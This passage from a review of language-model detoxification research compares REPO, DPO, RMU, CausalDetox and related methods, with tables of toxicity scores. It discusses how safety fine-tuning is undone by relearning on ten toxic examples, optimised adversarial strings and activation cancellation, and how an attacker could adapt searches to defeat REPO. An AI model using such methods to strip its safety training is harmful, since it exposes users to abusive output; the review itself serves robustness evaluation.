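| Before any attack | 0.206 | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.363 | 0.332 |
| After training on ten toxic examples | 0.294 | 0.357 | 0.377 | 0.463 | 0.678 |
| After training on clean examples | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.314 |
| With the average difference cancelled | 0.308 | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.525 | 0.335 |

Ten toxic examples undid 29% of REPO's improvement and 46% of DPO's (calculated). Cancelling the average difference undid about a third of each improvement and left the two models almost equally toxic. REPO had the lowest score in every row, making it the most robust of the five treatments. It had not removed the ability to write toxic text, though, because ten examples would then hardly have been enough to bring so much back.

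One possible reason is that REPO's classifier is attached only to the last layer before the output. Most of the changes it causes are in the later layers, so earlier layers may still separate toxic text from clean, and a little training could reconnect them to the output. Training a new classifier on each layer's states after treatment would show whether the earlier layers still separate the two, but the paper reports no such test.

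The clean examples did almost no harm, which seems to contradict Hawkins and colleagues. But they came from the same set of clean continuations used for training in the treatments, and there were far fewer of them than Dolly's 15,000 records, so this was an easier test than ordinary use of a downloaded model.

As a control, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also trained the smallest GPT-2 only on the clean continuations with the ordinary next-word loss, which is close to the original form of detoxifying fine-tuning. Toxicity on the challenging prompts fell from 0.512 to 0.445, compared with 0.191 for REPO, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 28 to 46. These results are much worse than DAPT's in 2020, probably because the clean text was GPT-2's own most probable output, which is repetitive and narrow. The researchers didn't attack this version, so its resistance to an optimised string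 is unknown.

### Why Gemma resisted

DPO failed completely against the optimised string on GPT-2 Medium but resisted it well on Gemma 2B. The two experiments differed in several ways. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues trained all of GPT-2's weights, but on Gemma they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Gemma is also several times larger. Their DPO runs on Gemma used a learning rate ten times higher, a smaller $\beta$, and half as many passes through the data.

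The attack may have been weaker on Gemma. The optimised string raised toxicity by no more than 0.033 in any of the five Gemma models, including the NPO model, which was nearly as toxic as untreated Gemma from the start. Cancelling the average difference changed toxicity by no more than 0.004 in any of them, although it had worked on four of the five GPT-2 models. Five such different treatments are unlikely to have all made Gemma robust. Searching for a string is also harder on Gemma, because its vocabulary is about five times as large as GPT-2's.

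Gemma's toxic output was not hard to recover by other means. Ten toxic examples raised the toxicity of the RMU version from 0.356 to 0.579, well above the untreated model, and that of the DPO version from 0.244 to 0.304. The optimised string raised the DPO version's toxicity only slightly, from 0.244 to 0.269, but this doesn't tell us much about DPO because the string did not succeed against any version of Gemma in the experiment.

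### Passing one's own attacks

The same doubt applies, less strongly, to REPO on GPT-2 Medium. The attack clearly works there, since it defeated DPO, but it barely affected the REPO model. The search seems poorly suited to REPO because it tries to make the treated model's internal states match the original's at selected layers. REPO changes those states heavily in the later layers, so the search may have had little to guide it. An attacker who knew how REPO works could target earlier layers, or ignore the states and search directly for prompts that produce toxic words, as Wallace and colleagues did in 2019.

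The paper's appendix lists the settings for each treatment and for relearning, but not the string length or the number of search steps and restarts. Readers therefore can't tell how thorough the search was, and a longer one might have done better.

RMU's history is a reason for caution about REPO. Standard optimised strings didn't work against RMU in early tests, but later researchers got much better results by slightly changing the attacker's loss. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used this improved attack on REPO, which withstood it, but the attack was designed to defeat REPO's predecessors. An attack that someone else designs for REPO would be a more informative test.

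Their evaluation also relied on Perspective alone, with no human raters, as they acknowledge. They argue that REPO never trained against Perspective and that its changes inside the network are better evidence than any one classifier's scores. REPO did have no chance to exploit Perspective's errors, but the internal changes show only that the model treats toxic text differently, not that people would find its output less offensive.

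### Training on more toxic text to get less toxic output

REPO tries to make a model unable to distinguish toxic text from clean, while another line of work tries to make it better at distinguishing them. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) mixed text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, into the pretraining data of fairly small models. Without further treatment, models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text, as expected.

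The result changed when the researchers used inference-time intervention, which shifts selected internal signals away from toxicity as the model generates text. Toxicity then fell as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose to about 10%. Beyond that it rose again, but it stayed below the toxicity of a model trained on clean data and given the same intervention. With only a weak intervention, the model trained with toxic data was the least toxic in the comparison and had the lowest next-word loss.

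A likely explanation is that a model trained on more abusive text represents abuse more distinctly, which gives a clearer direction to steer away from. This fits Welbl and colleagues' finding that even strict filtering of the pretraining data left much of the distinction in place. Models seem to pick up a little abuse even after filtering, and it may be easier to control if they have learned to recognise it well.

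The method only suppresses toxic output. It works because the model has learned a great deal about abuse, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the intervention, which makes it more toxic than a model trained on clean data. The method therefore makes most sense for a company that keeps its weights private and controls how the model generates text.

### How the 2026 papers test their methods

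Other detoxification papers from 2026 make more modest claims or use easier tests than REPO. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the numbers representing the input text and leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't remove anything from the model. Yidou-Weng and colleagues' method of steering by predicted toxicity also works during generation, and their comparison used the non-toxic prompts from 2020.

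Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim in *CausalDetox*, writing that part of their method "permanently unlearns toxic representations". The method scores attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. Each head's score is the estimated probability that a text would be toxic with the head's signal and would not be toxic without it. They then either steer the highest-scoring heads during generation or fine-tune them.

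Their prompts come from three collections: machine-written hate speech (ToxiGen), implicit hate speech written by people, and toxic comments paired with polite rewrites. None of the prompts is an optimised string. They ran no adaptive attack or relearning test, and scored most of the output with Detoxify.

The evidence for permanent unlearning is mainly a single comparison on Llama 3 8B with the ToxiGen prompts:

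| Llama 3 8B | Average toxicity |
|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.250 |
| 18 heads fine-tuned, no steering | 0.220 |
| 36 heads fine-tuned, no steering | 0.231 |
| 36 heads steered, no fine-tuning | 0.183 |
| 36 heads fine-tuned and steered | 0.169 |

Fine-tuning alone lowered toxicity by at most 12% (calculated), a drop of 0.030, which is smaller than the paper's uncertainty of ±0.034 for the untreated score. Fine-tuning twice as many heads helped less. With 36 heads, fine-tuning accounts for only about a quarter of the total reduction (calculated) and the rest needs steering at run time, although Wang, Chen and colleagues say that fine-tuning captures most of the potential gains.

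The researchers also fine-tuned a model on ToxiGen and tested it on the other two collections, and they interpret the results as a sign that the unlearning generalises. Steering was on in all of these runs, so they don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The human evaluation covered only steering. Two of the paper's authors rated replies to 60 prompts, and the share of toxic replies fell from 24% to 18%, or about three texts.

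The word "unlearning" is doubtful because the fine-tuning rewards the selected heads for becoming better predictors of toxicity. The paper's plot of one head shows toxic and clean text further apart after training than before. REPO's objective is nearly the opposite. Concentrating toxicity in a few heads could make it easier to steer or remove later, but the fine-tuning alone teaches the model to represent toxicity more clearly.

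When Wang, Chen and colleagues switched off the 36 highest-scoring heads, toxicity fell by only 16%, to 0.209. These heads are about 3.5% of the model's 1,024, so they contribute disproportionately, but most of the toxic output doesn't depend on them. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that no small group of neurons accounts for most of DPO's effect.
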